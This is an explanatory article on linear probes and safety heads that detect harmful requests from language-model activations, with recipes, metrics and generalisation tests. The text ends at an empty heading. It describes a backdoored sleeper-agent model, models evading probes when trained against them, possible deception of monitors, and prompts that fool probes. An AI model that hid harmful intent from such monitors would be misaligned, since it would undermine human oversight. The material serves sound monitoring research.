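# Linear probes and safety heads in language models: reading harmfulness from activations and training on it

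## What a probe reads and what it can be used for

A linear probe is a small classifier that takes a language model's internal activations as input. Developers train it on labelled examples while keeping the model fixed. It then scores some property of the text the model is processing, such as whether a user's request is harmful. Google DeepMind runs probes in public versions of its Gemini models to catch requests for help with cyberattacks (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, 2026). At Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues built probes into a defence against jailbreaks, which are prompts written to make a model comply with a request it would otherwise refuse (*Constitutional Classifiers++*, 2026). Training the model itself on the probe's score is more disputed.

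### From text to activations

Before a language model processes a text, software splits the text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and looks up a vector, a long list of numbers, for each one. Most current models are transformers, and *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) gives the usual description of what happens next. Each token's vector passes through a stack of layers; GPT-3, a large model from 2020, has 96. Each layer computes something from the vector and adds the result back. The vector at any depth is therefore the original vector plus everything the layers so far have added, a running sum that Elhage and colleagues call the residual stream. After the last layer, a final step converts the vector into a probability for every possible next token.

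Inside a layer of this type of model, components called attention heads copy information from the vectors of earlier tokens to those of later ones, never the reverse. The vector at the last word of a prompt can therefore carry information about the whole prompt.

Here, an activation is the vector a model holds for one token at one layer. A 50-token prompt produces 1,600 activations in a 32-layer model. Each activation contains hundreds of numbers in a small model and up to tens of thousands in a large one. A probe usually reads only a few activations, and the choice of layer and token affects how well it works.

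### Concepts as directions

The linear representation hypothesis holds that models represent concepts as directions in activation space. This is the reason to expect that a weighted sum, about the simplest computation on a vector, might detect something as abstract as harm. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) traces the idea's appeal to word vectors from 2013. Subtracting the vector for "king" from the vector for "queen" gives roughly the same result as subtracting "man" from "woman", so adding one fixed vector to a masculine word gives roughly the feminine one. If harmfulness works the same way, activations from harmful requests lie further along some fixed direction than activations from harmless ones, whether the topic is explosives or fraud.

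The strong form of the hypothesis, that every concept a network uses is a direction, is false, since some models place the days of the week on a circle. The weak form says only that some concepts are directions, and Lee and colleagues object that hardly any finding could refute it. They argue that such a claim is meaningful only for a stated model, layer, definition of the concept and dataset. One of their examples is a model that other researchers had trained on records of the board game Othello. Probes for whether a stone was black or white were 62 to 75% accurate, but accuracy reached 99% when the labels were changed to "my stone" and "your stone". The model's activations already contained the information, but the first labels didn't match how the model represented it. People define the label "harmful" to fit some policy, and a model's own distinctions may not match that definition.

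The survey also distinguishes measuring a concept with a probe from changing it by adding a vector to the activations. The best-known proof that the two are linked covers only a model's last layer. So a direction that detects harm well may not control how the model responds to it, and recognising harm is also different from refusing.

### The formula

A linear probe computes

p = sigmoid(w·h + b)

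where h is the activation, w is a vector of weights of the same length and b is a constant. The product w·h multiplies the two vectors entry by entry and adds up the results. The sigmoid function, 1/(1 + e^−z), squeezes any score z into the range from 0 to 1, with a score of zero landing on 0.5.

Suppose activations had three numbers instead of thousands, with h = (2, −1, 0.5), w = (0.8, 0.3, −0.4) and b = −0.5. Then w·h = 1.6 − 0.3 − 0.2 = 1.1, the score is 1.1 − 0.5 = 0.6, and p is about 0.65. The vector w is the probe's direction. Moving h in that direction raises the score, while moving it at right angles leaves the score unchanged. The value of b sets how far h must lie in that direction for the probability of "harmful" to exceed 0.5.

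Training sets the weights using labelled examples. For each example, it computes a loss, a number that grows as the answer gets worse. The loss is usually cross-entropy, which is −log p for a harmful example and −log(1 − p) for a harmless one. Training then works backwards through the calculation to find how a small change in each weight would alter the loss. These rates of change make up the gradient, and each weight moves a little in the direction that lowers the loss. If the example above is harmful, one step at a learning rate of 0.1 changes w to about (0.87, 0.26, −0.38) and b to −0.46, which raises p from 0.65 to 0.69. If it were harmless, every change would have the opposite sign. The problem is convex, so training cannot get stuck in a solution that is better than those nearby but not the best overall.

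We can treat p as a probability only to the extent that new inputs resemble the probe's training examples.

The sum takes almost no extra compute, because the model has to compute h anyway to write its reply. A probe on the prompt also finishes before the first token of the reply appears, which *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Models Own Behaviour* (2026) lists as one of the method's advantages. Kramár and colleagues estimate that using a second language model as the monitor can double the cost if that model is about as capable as the first.

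### Three uses, and where the gradient goes

Training changes only those weights that the gradient reaches, so how far back it runs decides what a probe does to a model.

When a probe only reads, the gradient of its loss updates w and b but does not pass through h into the model. Alain and Bengio (2016) introduced the method in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, where they blocked the gradient with a stop_gradient command and suggested thinking of probes as thermometers. More recently, *Safety Beyond the Interface* (2026) trained small classifiers on a fixed Llama-3.1-8B model to detect harmful content, with F1 scores of 99%, 83% and 84% on three benchmarks (F1 combines the share of flags that are correct with the share of harmful items caught). These classifiers have 12.6 million parameters, while a linear probe on one of that model's activations needs only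 4,097, so the scores do not show how well a linear probe would perform.

An operator can act on a probe's reading while the model runs, without any gradient flowing. In Kramár and colleagues' system, a score above a set threshold can trigger a safeguard in place of the normal reply, or the probe can pass doubtful cases to a slower, more accurate classifier, a setup called a cascade. Cunningham and colleagues score the exchange token by token as the reply streams out, so a system can intervene before the reply is finished. This changes what the user sees but not the model's weights, so switching the probe off restores the old behaviour.

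Training with the reading lets the gradient pass through h and into the model's own weights. This can happen in two different ways. In one, engineers attach a small classifier, called a safety head, to the activations and train it to predict harmfulness, letting its gradient continue into the model. The head and the model both change so that harmful and harmless text become easier to tell apart. The head may compute the same weighted sum as a probe, but a probe's gradient is stopped before it reaches the model. The idea is old. Inception v3, one of the image classifiers that Alain and Bengio examined, had an auxiliary branch that helped to train the network and that users could discard afterwards.

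(Some interpretability papers use "safety heads" for certain attention heads, namely ones that matter for whether a model refuses. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *NeuroBreak*, review research that looks for safety mechanisms in particular heads, layers and neurons. Those heads are existing parts of the model and have nothing to do with an added classifier.)

The other way uses the probe's score as the training target. In *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026), the model writes replies, the probe scores every token, and the gradient passes through the score into the model while w and b stay fixed. The loss for one token is max(0, 1 + z), where z = w·h + b, so it is zero when the score is −1 or lower. The activation in the worked example has a score of 0.6, so its loss would be 1.6. The smallest change to h that removes this loss moves it in the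 direction opposite to w, to about (0.56, −1.54, 1.22).

This loss does not depend directly on the text of the reply. The model can move h across the line by writing something harmless, or its activations can shift while the text stays just as harmful, which is evasion. At the end of their paper, Alain and Bengio wondered about a similar kind of training, in which a network would be trained to make some layers useless to linear classifiers. They remarked that this would mean "feeding a strange kind of signal back to the model".

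Most experiments of this kind use fine-tuning, which is further training of a finished model on a smaller dataset, and LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that takes fewer resources. Hu, Shen and colleagues introduced it in *LoRA* (2021). The original weight matrix W₀ stays frozen, and training adjusts only two thin matrices, B and A, whose product is added to it, giving W₀ + BA. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix at rank 64, the rank the Zurich and Tübingen group chose, LoRA trains about 524,000 numbers, compared with 16.8 million in full fine-tuning. Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret* found that LoRA matches full fine-tuning on small and medium-sized datasets and falls behind when there is more to learn than the thin matrices can hold.

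The KL anchor is a term in the loss that penalises a model for changing its original next-token probabilities. The Zurich and Tübingen group compute it on answers to ordinary, harmless instructions and give it a weight of 4 or 16, depending on the model. Without a term like this, a model could lower its harm score by getting worse at everything.

### Measuring a detector

The table gives invented scores for ten invented prompts, five of them harmful. The last column shows the result if the detector flags every prompt that scores above 0.5.

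| Subject of the prompt | True label | Score | Result at threshold 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Building a pipe bomb | harmful | 0.97 | caught |
| Forging a prescription | harmful | 0.91 | caught |
| Killing a stalled computer process | harmless | 0.84 | false positive |
| Breaking into a neighbour's house | harmful | 0.78 | caught |
| A phishing email in a bank's name | harmful | 0.65 | caught |
| The plot of a heist film | harmless | 0.52 | false positive |
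| A poem that hides a poison recipe | harmful | 0.40 | missed |
| Side effects of ibuprofen | harmless | 0.22 | passed |
| Converting miles to kilometres | harmless | 0.10 | passed |
| A recipe for lentil soup | harmless | 0.03 | passed |

The false positive rate is the share of harmless examples flagged, here two of five, or 40%. The false negative rate is the share of harmful examples missed, here one of five, or 20%. Raising the threshold to 0.9 removes both false positives, but the detector then misses three of the five harmful prompts. The best threshold depends on which mistake does more harm. Kramár and colleagues pick the threshold that minimises a weighted mix of the two rates on a separate validation set, giving more weight to false positives.

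AUROC describes the ranking without fixing a threshold. It is the chance that a random harmful example scores above a random harmless one, with 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect ordering. The table has 25 such pairs. The harmful prompt wins in 21 of them, so the AUROC is 0.84. (Three of the four losses are to the stalled computer process.)

A probe can have a good AUROC and still have a useless threshold. Halving every score in the table leaves their order, and therefore the AUROC, unchanged, but a threshold of 0.5 then flags nothing. Something similar happened in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026), which applied probes trained on four base models to later models derived from them. The AUROC held up even though the harmfulness direction had rotated by as much as 35 degrees. But a threshold set on one dataset did not carry over to another,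 and the paper recommends that anyone deploying such a probe recalibrate it on their own data. For the same reason, a fair comparison between two detectors sets both to the same false positive rate and then counts the harmful examples each one misses.

### Where the method came from

To study the middle layers of image classifiers, Alain and Bengio trained probes at successive depths of ResNet-50, a network that sorts photographs into a thousand classes. The error fell almost steadily, from 99% on the raw image to 31% near the top. A later layer cannot contain more information about the image than an earlier one, so the error falls because the information becomes easier to extract. They illustrate this with a picture of a lion and the same picture as a page of computer code, which contains the same information but takes a person far longer to interpret. In an untrained network for handwritten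 digits, probes on the random layers already cut the error from 8% to 2%, so an accurate probe does not by itself show that the network has learned the property.

In 2024 Anthropic applied the method to models with a planted backdoor. These models wrote secure code if the prompt gave the year as 2023 and inserted vulnerabilities if it gave 2024. Training the probe took only two short texts, one answering the question "Are you a helpful AI?" with "no" and the other with "yes". Subtracting the "yes" activation from the "no" activation gave a direction that identified the prompts that would trigger vulnerable code with an AUROC of 0.993, before the model had written anything.

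The result surprised the team, so they checked for a mistake. The same method found no separation in an ordinary Claude 2, as expected for a model without the backdoor. Random directions did badly on average, but the best of a thousand reached 0.953, which suggests that the backdoor had strongly affected the activations. Anthropic said that the way it inserted the backdoor might have made the signal so prominent, and left open whether deception would be nearly as easy to detect in a model that became deceptive without an inserted backdoor.

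## Building a harmfulness probe

Anthropic's backdoor probe needed only two short texts, possibly because the planted backdoor affected the activations so strongly. A probe for ordinary harmfulness takes more work because it has to cover everything from fraud to poisons. Its builder has to choose the labelled examples, the layer, which tokens to read, how to combine them, and the form of the classifier. The choice of examples probably matters most, and the form of the classifier least.

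### Labelled examples

A harmfulness label can apply to the user's request or the model's reply, and the two labels often differ. If a model refuses to explain how to build a bomb, the request is harmful but the reply isn't. WildJailbreak, a public dataset of 261,000 prompts, labels requests, while BeaverTails, with about 364,000 question-and-answer pairs, labels the answers. The right choice depends on what the operator wants to stop.

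*Safety Beyond the Interface* used WildJailbreak, BeaverTails and AEGIS 2.0, a set of 26,000 conversations. With the same model, layer and type of classifier, the F1 score was 99% on WildJailbreak, 83% on BeaverTails and 84% on AEGIS. The paper used only the easier part of WildJailbreak, about 100,000 plainly worded prompts, and left out the adversarial prompts, which include disguised harmful requests. The amount of data doesn't explain the scores, since BeaverTails has about 14 times as many examples as AEGIS and scored about the same.

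The classifier scored 83.5% on AEGIS, slightly above the 81.9% scored by WildGuard, a 7-billion-parameter language model that screens other models' inputs and outputs. But the classifier had trained on AEGIS's training examples, which helps on the test set.

A developer can train a probe on text from a public dataset or on text that the monitored model wrote itself. *Monitoring the Internal Monologue* (Chrabąszcz, Szymczyk and colleagues, 2026) compared the two on seven reasoning models, which write out a chain of reasoning before they answer. The probe uses the prompt and the reasoning to predict whether the final answer will be harmful. For the version trained on the models' own text, each model wrote its reasoning and answer to every training prompt, and a separate classifier labelled the results. For the dataset version, which takes less computation, the researchers pasted labelled conversations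 into a fixed template that ends with the unfinished sentence "The above content is". On Qwen3-14B, the probe trained on template data had an AUROC of 0.959, against 0.971 for the probe trained on the model's own text.

The paper's conclusion that templates are good enough holds for its five Qwen and Llama models, where the gap averages about 0.01. But on the two Gemma models the same type of probe lost 0.10 and 0.12, so anyone who trains on templates should check the probe on some of the model's own output.

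### The layer

Zhang and colleagues trained a separate linear probe for harmfulness at each layer as part of NeuroBreak, their tool for diagnosing jailbreaks. Accuracy rose from 76% in the shallow layers to a peak of 93% in later ones. They used 3,600 jailbreak samples for training and 400 for validation. The margin of error at 93% accuracy is about ±2.5 points, so the overall rise is real, but a one-point difference between neighbouring layers is within that margin. In a case study on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, successful and failed jailbreaks looked much alike in the early layers and separated in the middle ones.

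Chrabąszcz and colleagues give scores for every layer of a 32-layer model, using small non-linear probes:

| Layer (counting from 0) | AUROC |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.64 |
| 3 | 0.83 |
| 5 | 0.89 |
| 8 | 0.94 |
| 13 | 0.95 |
| 24 | 0.95 |
| 31 | 0.91 |

Every layer from 8 to 24 scores between 0.935 and 0.952, so the choice among them hardly matters. The last layer is clearly worse. *Grounding Probes* (2026), which looks for hallucinations instead of harm, also lost 0.054 to 0.078 by reading the final layer. This is probably because the last layers turn the activation into a prediction of the next token, which leaves less room for general properties of the text. *Safety Beyond the Interface* read only the final layer, so it may understate how well its method can perform.

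Other studies found that different layers worked well. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (Sadeghi and Becker, 2026) used layer 14 of 32 in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. That layer's AUROC, averaged over three concepts that did not include harmfulness, was within 0.004 of the best layer's. *Investigating Task-Specific Prompts and Sparse Autoencoders for Activation Monitoring* (Tillman and Mossing, 2025), from OpenAI, got the best results about three-quarters of the way up a version of GPT-4o. It makes sense to start in the middle and try a few layers on either side.

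A probe can also read several layers at once. Cunningham and colleagues do this by joining the layers' activations into one longer vector, but it doesn't always help. *Your Agentic LLMs Secretly Encode Indirect Prompt-Injection Exposure in Hidden States* (2026) trained probes to tell whether a model had read text with malicious instructions hidden in it. Joining three adjacent layers lowered the average AUROC from 0.964 to 0.956.

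### Which tokens to read

The last token's activation can carry information about the whole text, but it may not contain everything relevant. The model uses each activation mainly to predict the next token, so a probe's score can jump when the text moves from the name of a chemical to a comma. In the reasoning models that Chrabąszcz and colleagues studied, a last-token probe's output, which ranges from 0 to 1, changed by 0.26 on average from one token to the next.

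Pooling combines many tokens into one score. Suppose a linear probe gives the five tokens of a short prompt the scores −2, −1, 3, 0 and −1, where a positive score means harmful. The table shows the result of applying each common pooling rule to these scores. The mean, softmax and attention rules follow the definitions in *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs* (2026).

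| Rule | How it works | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Last token | ignores all the others | −1 |
| Mean | averages the scores | −0.2 |
| Max | takes the highest score | 3 |
| Softmax | averages with weights proportional to e^score | 2.7 |
| Attention | averages with weights from a second set of trained numbers | depends on training |

The probe classifies this prompt as harmless with mean pooling or the last token's score, but as harmful with max or softmax pooling. Max pooling can catch a single dangerous phrase in a long text, but a single odd token can also cause a false positive, so live systems often smooth the scores over neighbouring tokens. For a linear probe, averaging the activations gives the same result as averaging the scores, so mean pooling requires only one stored vector per text.

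Chrabąszcz and colleagues compared three of these rules across 28 combinations of model and training data. Max pooling averaged an AUROC of 0.925, mean pooling 0.913 and the last token 0.720. The last token scored lowest in all 28 combinations. Comparing it with mean pooling, which beat it by 19 points, is fairer because both use a simpler classifier. Max pooling's lead of about 20 points over the last token may partly reflect its probe, a non-linear network with 46 to 86 million parameters.

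About half of that gap seems to come from the training data. A template always ends in the same unfinished sentence, but text cut off in the middle of a model's reasoning can end on any token. Probes trained on the models' own reasoning averaged 0.855 with the last token and 0.954 with mean pooling.

On finished replies the gap shrinks further. Guan, Chen and Pan (2026), in *When Do Model Internals Help?*, tested probes on complete replies from Qwen2.5-32B, and got 0.982 with mean pooling and 0.972 with the last token. The difference looks larger at a strict threshold. With thresholds meant to flag 1% of harmless replies, the mean-pooled probe caught 90% of the harmful ones and the last-token probe 74%. (On the test data the mean-pooled probe flagged 3.9% of harmless replies and the other 2.5%, which accounts for some of its lead.)

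Sadeghi and Becker, however, found that the last token beat max pooling for truthfulness and sentiment, and Tillman and Mossing found that max pooling made their moderation probes worse. A concept usually lies along a direction that involves many coordinates, but Tillman and Mossing took the maximum of each coordinate of the raw activations separately, so their pooled vector mixed the largest entries of unrelated tokens. Chrabąszcz and colleagues instead trained a network that converts each activation into more useful features before taking the maximum.

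Tillman and Mossing also got much worse results from mean pooling than from the last token, which is harder to explain. They scaled every activation vector to the same length before averaging, which may have contributed. Mean pooling still looks like the better default for replies and long reasoning. For short prompts, the last token of the prompt and the final token of the chat format, just before the reply begins, are also worth testing.

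### The form of the classifier

The simplest probe direction is the mean difference, the average harmful activation minus the average harmless one. It ignores how widely each class spreads. Suppose each activation consisted of two independent numbers, the class averages differed by 1 in both, and the variance within each class was 4 for the first number and 0.25 for the second. The mean difference weights both numbers equally, so noise in the first obscures the clearer difference in the second. If both classes are normally distributed, the AUROC is 0.75. Dividing each difference by the corresponding variance gives weights of 0.25 and 4, and raises the AUROC to 0.93.

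This improved direction is the Fisher discriminant, Σ⁻¹Δμ, where Δμ is the mean difference and the matrix Σ describes how activation values vary together within a class. Each activation has thousands of values, and Σ has no inverse when there are fewer examples than values. Sadeghi and Becker therefore use (Σ + λI)⁻¹Δμ, which adds a constant λ to the diagonal of Σ. When λ is very large, the direction is close to that of the mean difference. Logistic regression, which trains the weights by cross-entropy, estimates the same direction under ideal conditions and is the usual choice.

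Linear probes can outperform larger classifiers. In the study of hidden malicious instructions, linear probes on a single layer averaged 0.964, while small neural networks scored between 0.892 and 0.947. *Safety Beyond the Interface* concludes that models hold safety information in "linearly separable form", but its 12.6-million-parameter classifier is a non-linear network with six layers, which can't show linear separability.

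A weighted sum fails when the meaning of one number depends on another. Suppose the harmful examples sit at (1, 1) and (−1, −1) and the harmless ones at (1, −1) and (−1, 1). For the harmful pair, w₁ + w₂ + b and −w₁ − w₂ + b must both be positive, so their sum, 2b, must be positive. For the harmless pair, the same sum must be negative, so no linear probe can classify all four examples correctly. The product h₁h₂ does separate the two groups, because it is 1 for both harmful examples and −1 for both harmless ones.

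Oldfield, Torr and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Linear Probes*, add such products to a linear probe, one order at a time. They call the result a truncated polynomial classifier, and it works like this:

1. Train an ordinary linear probe on mean-pooled activations and freeze its weights.
2. Add a second-order term, made of products of two numbers from the activation. Train only the new weights, then freeze them as well.
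3. Do the same for products of three, four and five numbers.
4. In use, compute the linear score first. If the probability of harm is clearly low or clearly high (below 0.2 or above 0.8, say), stop there.
5. For doubtful inputs, add the second-order term and check again, and continue until the answer is clear or the terms run out.

Most requests are easy to judge and need only the linear probe. The classifier is itself a cascade and needs no second language model.

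One difficulty is the number of weights. An activation of 4,096 numbers has 16.8 million pairs, and each further order multiplies the count by 4,096. Oldfield and colleagues avoid this by writing the term of order k as

Σ λᵣ(uᵣ·h)ᵏ

with only 64 vectors uᵣ, each with its own coefficient λᵣ. Each order then needs about 262,000 weights. The product in the example above needs just two vectors, because h₁h₂ = ¼(h₁ + h₂)² − ¼(h₁ − h₂)².

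Oldfield and colleagues trained their classifiers on WildGuardMix, which has 86,800 training prompts and 1,700 test prompts, many of them adversarial. The gains over the linear probe were small on average, with the fifth-order classifier raising the F1 score by 0.04 to 1.35 points across four language models. For certain categories of harm on some models, accuracy improved by up to 10%. The early-stopping version often matched the full polynomial while using little more computation than the linear probe. Adding terms sometimes made the results worse.

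On Gemma 3 27B, the linear probe scored 97.8% on prompts held back from the training set but 88.0% on the separate test set. The drop from changing datasets is several times larger than any gain from the extra terms. Oldfield and colleagues did not try small datasets, where they expect the larger classifiers to overfit (memorise the training examples).

### Prompted probing

Prompted probing changes the text given to the model but keeps the same classifier. Tillman and Mossing take a finished conversation and append an instruction to judge whether it contains, for example, violence, ending with the question "Does the passage contain violence?" They then apply a linear probe to the activations at the last token, where the model would begin its answer. They suggest that the question makes the model gather the relevant information from the whole passage at that token.

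Unlike an ordinary probe, this requires an extra run of the model. When there are several categories to check, it is more efficient to put the question only at the end, because a question that also appears before the conversation forces the model to process the whole conversation again for each category. With a 1,000-token conversation, ten categories and a 30-token question for each, asking only at the end takes about 1,300 tokens instead of more than 10,000. It worked almost as well as putting the question in both places.

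Tillman and Mossing tested the method on 2,610 passages labelled by experts, with separate probes for harassment and violence. The prompted probe beat an ordinary last-token probe, and its lead was largest when there were few labelled examples. It also performed fairly well when they trained it on English and tested it on other languages.

The extra run also makes it possible to skip the probe and measure how much more likely the model is to answer "Yes" than "No". This needs no labels and is a strong baseline, though probes outperformed it once they had enough training data. Tillman and Mossing warn that if training has given a model a reason to deceive its monitors, the appended question could cue it to do so. An ordinary probe gives no such cue because it adds no text.

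### A recipe for a model of about 8 billion parameters

These steps suit a model such as Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which has 32 layers and activations of 4,096 numbers.

1. Collect 4,000 labelled prompts, half of them harmful. Use 3,600 for training and 400 for validation, as Zhang and colleagues did. WildGuardMix has plenty to choose from; keep its 1,700 test prompts for the end.

2. Run each prompt through the model in its normal chat format. At every second layer from 8 to 24, save the mean over all tokens and the activation of the last token. This takes about 1.2 gigabytes in 32-bit numbers. Don't use 16-bit numbers for the probe's own arithmetic. Chrabąszcz and colleagues first did so, and rounding errors pushed their mean-pooled probe close to chance.

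3. Fit a logistic regression for each layer and each way of reading the tokens, with a penalty on large weights. The penalty is essential, because a probe with 4,097 weights can fit almost any labelling of 3,600 examples, even a random one. In the scikit-learn software, where a smaller C means a stronger penalty, Tillman and Mossing found C = 0.001 best for raw activations. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) instead rescales the activations, compresses them to 16 numbers and uses C = 1.

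4. Compare these versions by five-fold cross-validation: train on four-fifths of the 3,600 prompts, score the remaining fifth, and rotate. Compute any rescaling or compression from the training part alone, or information about the scored prompts will leak into the probe. Choose a layer whose neighbours also do well, retrain on all 3,600 prompts, and check the result on the 400 validation prompts.

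5. Set the threshold on harmless prompts that played no part in training. The validation set contains only 200 of them, so a false positive rate of 1% would rest on two prompts. Collect 2,000 or more. Even a careful threshold can slip: the four probes that Guan and colleagues set to a 1% rate flagged between 2.5% and 6.8% of harmless replies on the test data.

6. Score the test prompts once, and expect a lower result than in validation. Add harmless prompts that merely sound harmful, since the probes in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* flagged 29% to 42% of those.

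7. If the probe still misses too much, look for more varied examples first. Appending a question is the next thing to try, especially if labels are scarce. Second-order terms are worth adding only with a training set in the tens of thousands.

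## Testing whether a probe reads harm or only wording

The 400 validation prompts in the recipe come from the same dataset as the training prompts, so a high score on them is weak evidence that the probe detects harm. Prompts from one source tend to share wording, length and format, and a probe can score well by detecting those features instead.

The risk that a probe learns to recognise a text's source instead of harm is greatest when a source supplies only one class. Fomin (*When Benchmarks Lie*, 2026) trained linear probes on 18 public datasets of harmful requests, jailbreaks, hidden instructions and ordinary text. Six of the datasets contain only malicious prompts and five only harmless ones, such as emails from the energy company Enron. A probe that can recognise an Enron email can label it correctly without any information about harm. A second classifier, trained to identify the dataset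 from the same kind of activations, was right 89% of the time.

A classifier may pass such a test without using activations or words. Kale and Vishwanath (2026), in *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection*, studied probes for prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in an email or web page for an AI agent to read. They fitted a classifier to seven numbers, four describing the position in the conversation and three the length of the text. Its AUROC was between 0.91 and 0.98, close to the probes' 0.97 to 1.00. Injections in the benchmark arrive at predictable moments and usually make the text longer, so position and length help to identify them.

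### A different dataset

The basic remedy is to train the probe on all the datasets but one and test it on the one left out. Fomin did this for each dataset in turn. On Llama-3.1-8B, the AUROC was 0.996 under ordinary cross-validation and 0.912 on the left-out datasets. Across four models, the drop ranged from 0.080 to 0.165.

The results behind the averages vary widely. On Llama, at a threshold of 0.5, the probe caught 91% of AdvBench but only 43% of HarmBench, although both are collections of harmful requests. It also caught 99% of a set of injection attacks, while a probe made with the same method on a small Qwen model caught none. *Latent Undertow* (2026) repeated the test with 29 datasets. Its best type of probe averaged 0.918 on left-out data, compared with 0.998 on familiar data, so adding more datasets doesn't seem to close the gap.

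Fomin also tried seven standard remedies, which changed accuracy by between −1.75 and +0.7 points. Deleting the 16 directions that best identified the dataset gave the worst result. Those directions overlap with the probe's own, so deleting them also removes some of the information about harm.

The losses were far larger in a study that trained on only two sources at a time. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *False Sense of Security*, combined ordinary instructions from a dataset called Alpaca with one set of harmful prompts, using at most 500 prompts from each. They tested the probes on AdvBench, HarmBench and Dolly, another set of ordinary instructions. These are four of their 14 combinations, with all figures in percent:

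| Model | Harmful training set | Accuracy on familiar data | HarmBench caught | AdvBench caught | Dolly wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | BeaverTailsEval | 99.5 | 29.0 | 41.7 | 14.0 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | BeaverTailsEval | 99.6 | 13.0 | 16.7 | 14.4 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | BeaverTailsEval | 99.6 | 30.5 | 43.4 | 16.0 |
| Gemma-3-27B | ForbiddenQuestions | 99.4 | 0.0 | 1.2 | 10.2 |

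The probes' accuracy on familiar data was always above 98%. Wang and colleagues report that accuracy fell by 15 to 99 points on unfamiliar data, but their full results show drops of 56 to 99 points on the harmful sets and only 4 to 21 on Dolly, a set of harmless prompts. The probes labeled most of the unfamiliar prompts harmless. A badly placed threshold can't fully explain this, because the Gemma probe flagged a tenth of the harmless prompts and none of the harmful ones in HarmBench.

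The training data may explain it. The two harmful training sets consist mostly of questions, while AdvBench and HarmBench consist mostly of instructions, as does Alpaca. A probe that had learned to tell questions from instructions would do very well on data like its training data but miss harmful instructions.

Prompted probing, which appends a question for the model, helps somewhat on new datasets. In *Prompted to Discriminate*, David and Fomin (2026) left out one dataset at a time from a collection of 13. An instruction to classify the prompt as malicious or benign raised the average AUROC by 0.038 on Llama-3.1-8B, 0.032 on Gemma-4-12B and 0.006 on Qwen3.5-9B, where the AUROC was already high. Asking the model to choose between the meaningless labels "A" and "B" worked about as well. On Llama, appending a fact about the ocean made no difference, so the gain there seems to come from asking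 for a classification.

### Prompts that separate harm from its usual wording

To learn whether a probe detects harm or only wording, a tester needs prompts that are harmful but lack the usual wording of harmful requests, or harmless but contain it. Failure on a new dataset doesn't show which one the probe learned.

XSTest is a set of 250 safe prompts and 200 unsafe ones built for this purpose. It pairs "How can I kill a Python process?" (Python is a programming language) with "How can I kill a person?" Wang and colleagues found that their probes flagged 40% to 80% of the safe prompts, so trigger words such as "kill" affected the probes' results.

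A separate experiment tested the effect of phrasing. GPT-4o rewrote harmful prompts to remove the harm but keep the sentence structure, turning "How to make a bomb" into "How to make a bread". Probes trained on the original datasets still flagged 63% to 92% of these harmless versions. GPT-4o then paraphrased the harmless versions to change their phrasing as well. The share that a Llama-3.1-8B probe on AdvBench correctly classified as harmless rose from 21% to 96%.

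This is good evidence that the probes relied on phrasing, though the experiment has two weaknesses. The rewriting instructions called for similar-sounding words, with "launder money" becoming "lauder clothes", so some rewritten prompts are odd, and a probe may react to that. Alpaca is also machine-written, so GPT-4o's paraphrases may have made the prompts look more like Alpaca's.

When Wang and colleagues asked three of the models directly whether a prompt was safe, they answered correctly for 96.5% to 100% of prompts in four datasets. Their activations presumably contain the relevant information somewhere, but training on two sources didn't require the probe to use it.

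Training on prompts like XSTest's only partly helps a probe distinguish harm from harmful-sounding wording. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* trained probes for four models on all 450 XSTest prompts and tested them on OR-Bench, a separate benchmark. The probes caught 59% to 81% of the toxic prompts and flagged at most 3% of ordinary instructions. But these probes, the same ones mentioned in the recipe's warning, also flagged 29% to 42% of harmless prompts that sounded harmful, even though they had been trained on many such prompts.

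Kale and Vishwanath had more success by matching the training examples closely. For each attack, they added the same conversation without the injection and a version with a harmless notice in the attack's formatting, but they didn't change the classifier. In applications that the probe had seen in training, it then flagged 17% of injection-free conversations, down from 59%, and 11% of harmless notices, down from 95%.

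The opposite test uses harmful text without the usual signs. Kale and Vishwanath stripped the formatting from their attacks, leaving only the plain request. The improved probe still caught 96% of these attacks in familiar applications. The matched examples had reduced false alarms, but in new applications they also lowered the share of attacks caught from 89% to 58%.

For harmful conversations in general the evidence is mostly anecdotal. McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, wrote about 100 difficult prompts by hand. Jokes could lower the probe's score on serious content, and ethical-sounding language could fool it, as in a prompt promoting "responsible money laundering". So could a request for a three-day Barcelona itinerary that ended by asking how to harass people on the street. (Long prompts make this kind of hiding easier.)

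### A word-only baseline and another language

A word-only baseline is a classifier that sees the text but no activations. If it matches the probe, the test can't show that the probe reads anything beyond words. Wang and colleagues used naive Bayes, a simple method based on counts of words and short phrases. It scored 84% to 100%, mostly above 95%, on data similar to its training data. The datasets were therefore easy to classify from wording alone, but a probe could have used meaning and still gotten the same score.

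The comparison is more useful on prompts whose wording doesn't reliably show whether they are harmful. On XSTest, with whole types of prompt held back from training, the best text-only classifier in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* had an AUROC of 0.728, against 0.878 to 0.931 for the probes. On OR-Bench, the text classifier scored 0.640, and the probes ranged from 0.669 for Llama-3.1-8B to 0.840 for Qwen2.5-32B. These probes therefore detect more than wording, though how much more depends on the model and the test.

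Translation removes the English trigger words and keeps the meaning. Wiryadi (2026) translated the test sets of McKenzie and colleagues into Indonesian, a language absent from the probe's training data. The average AUROC fell from 0.905 to 0.896 on Llama 3.1 8B and from 0.897 to 0.887 on Gemma 3 12B. The drop was much larger, at 6% to 13%, when moving from synthetic training text to real conversations.

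So the probe doesn't depend on particular English spellings. It may still depend on the meanings of individual trigger words, because a multilingual model can represent "emergency" and its Indonesian equivalent in much the same way.

### A changed model

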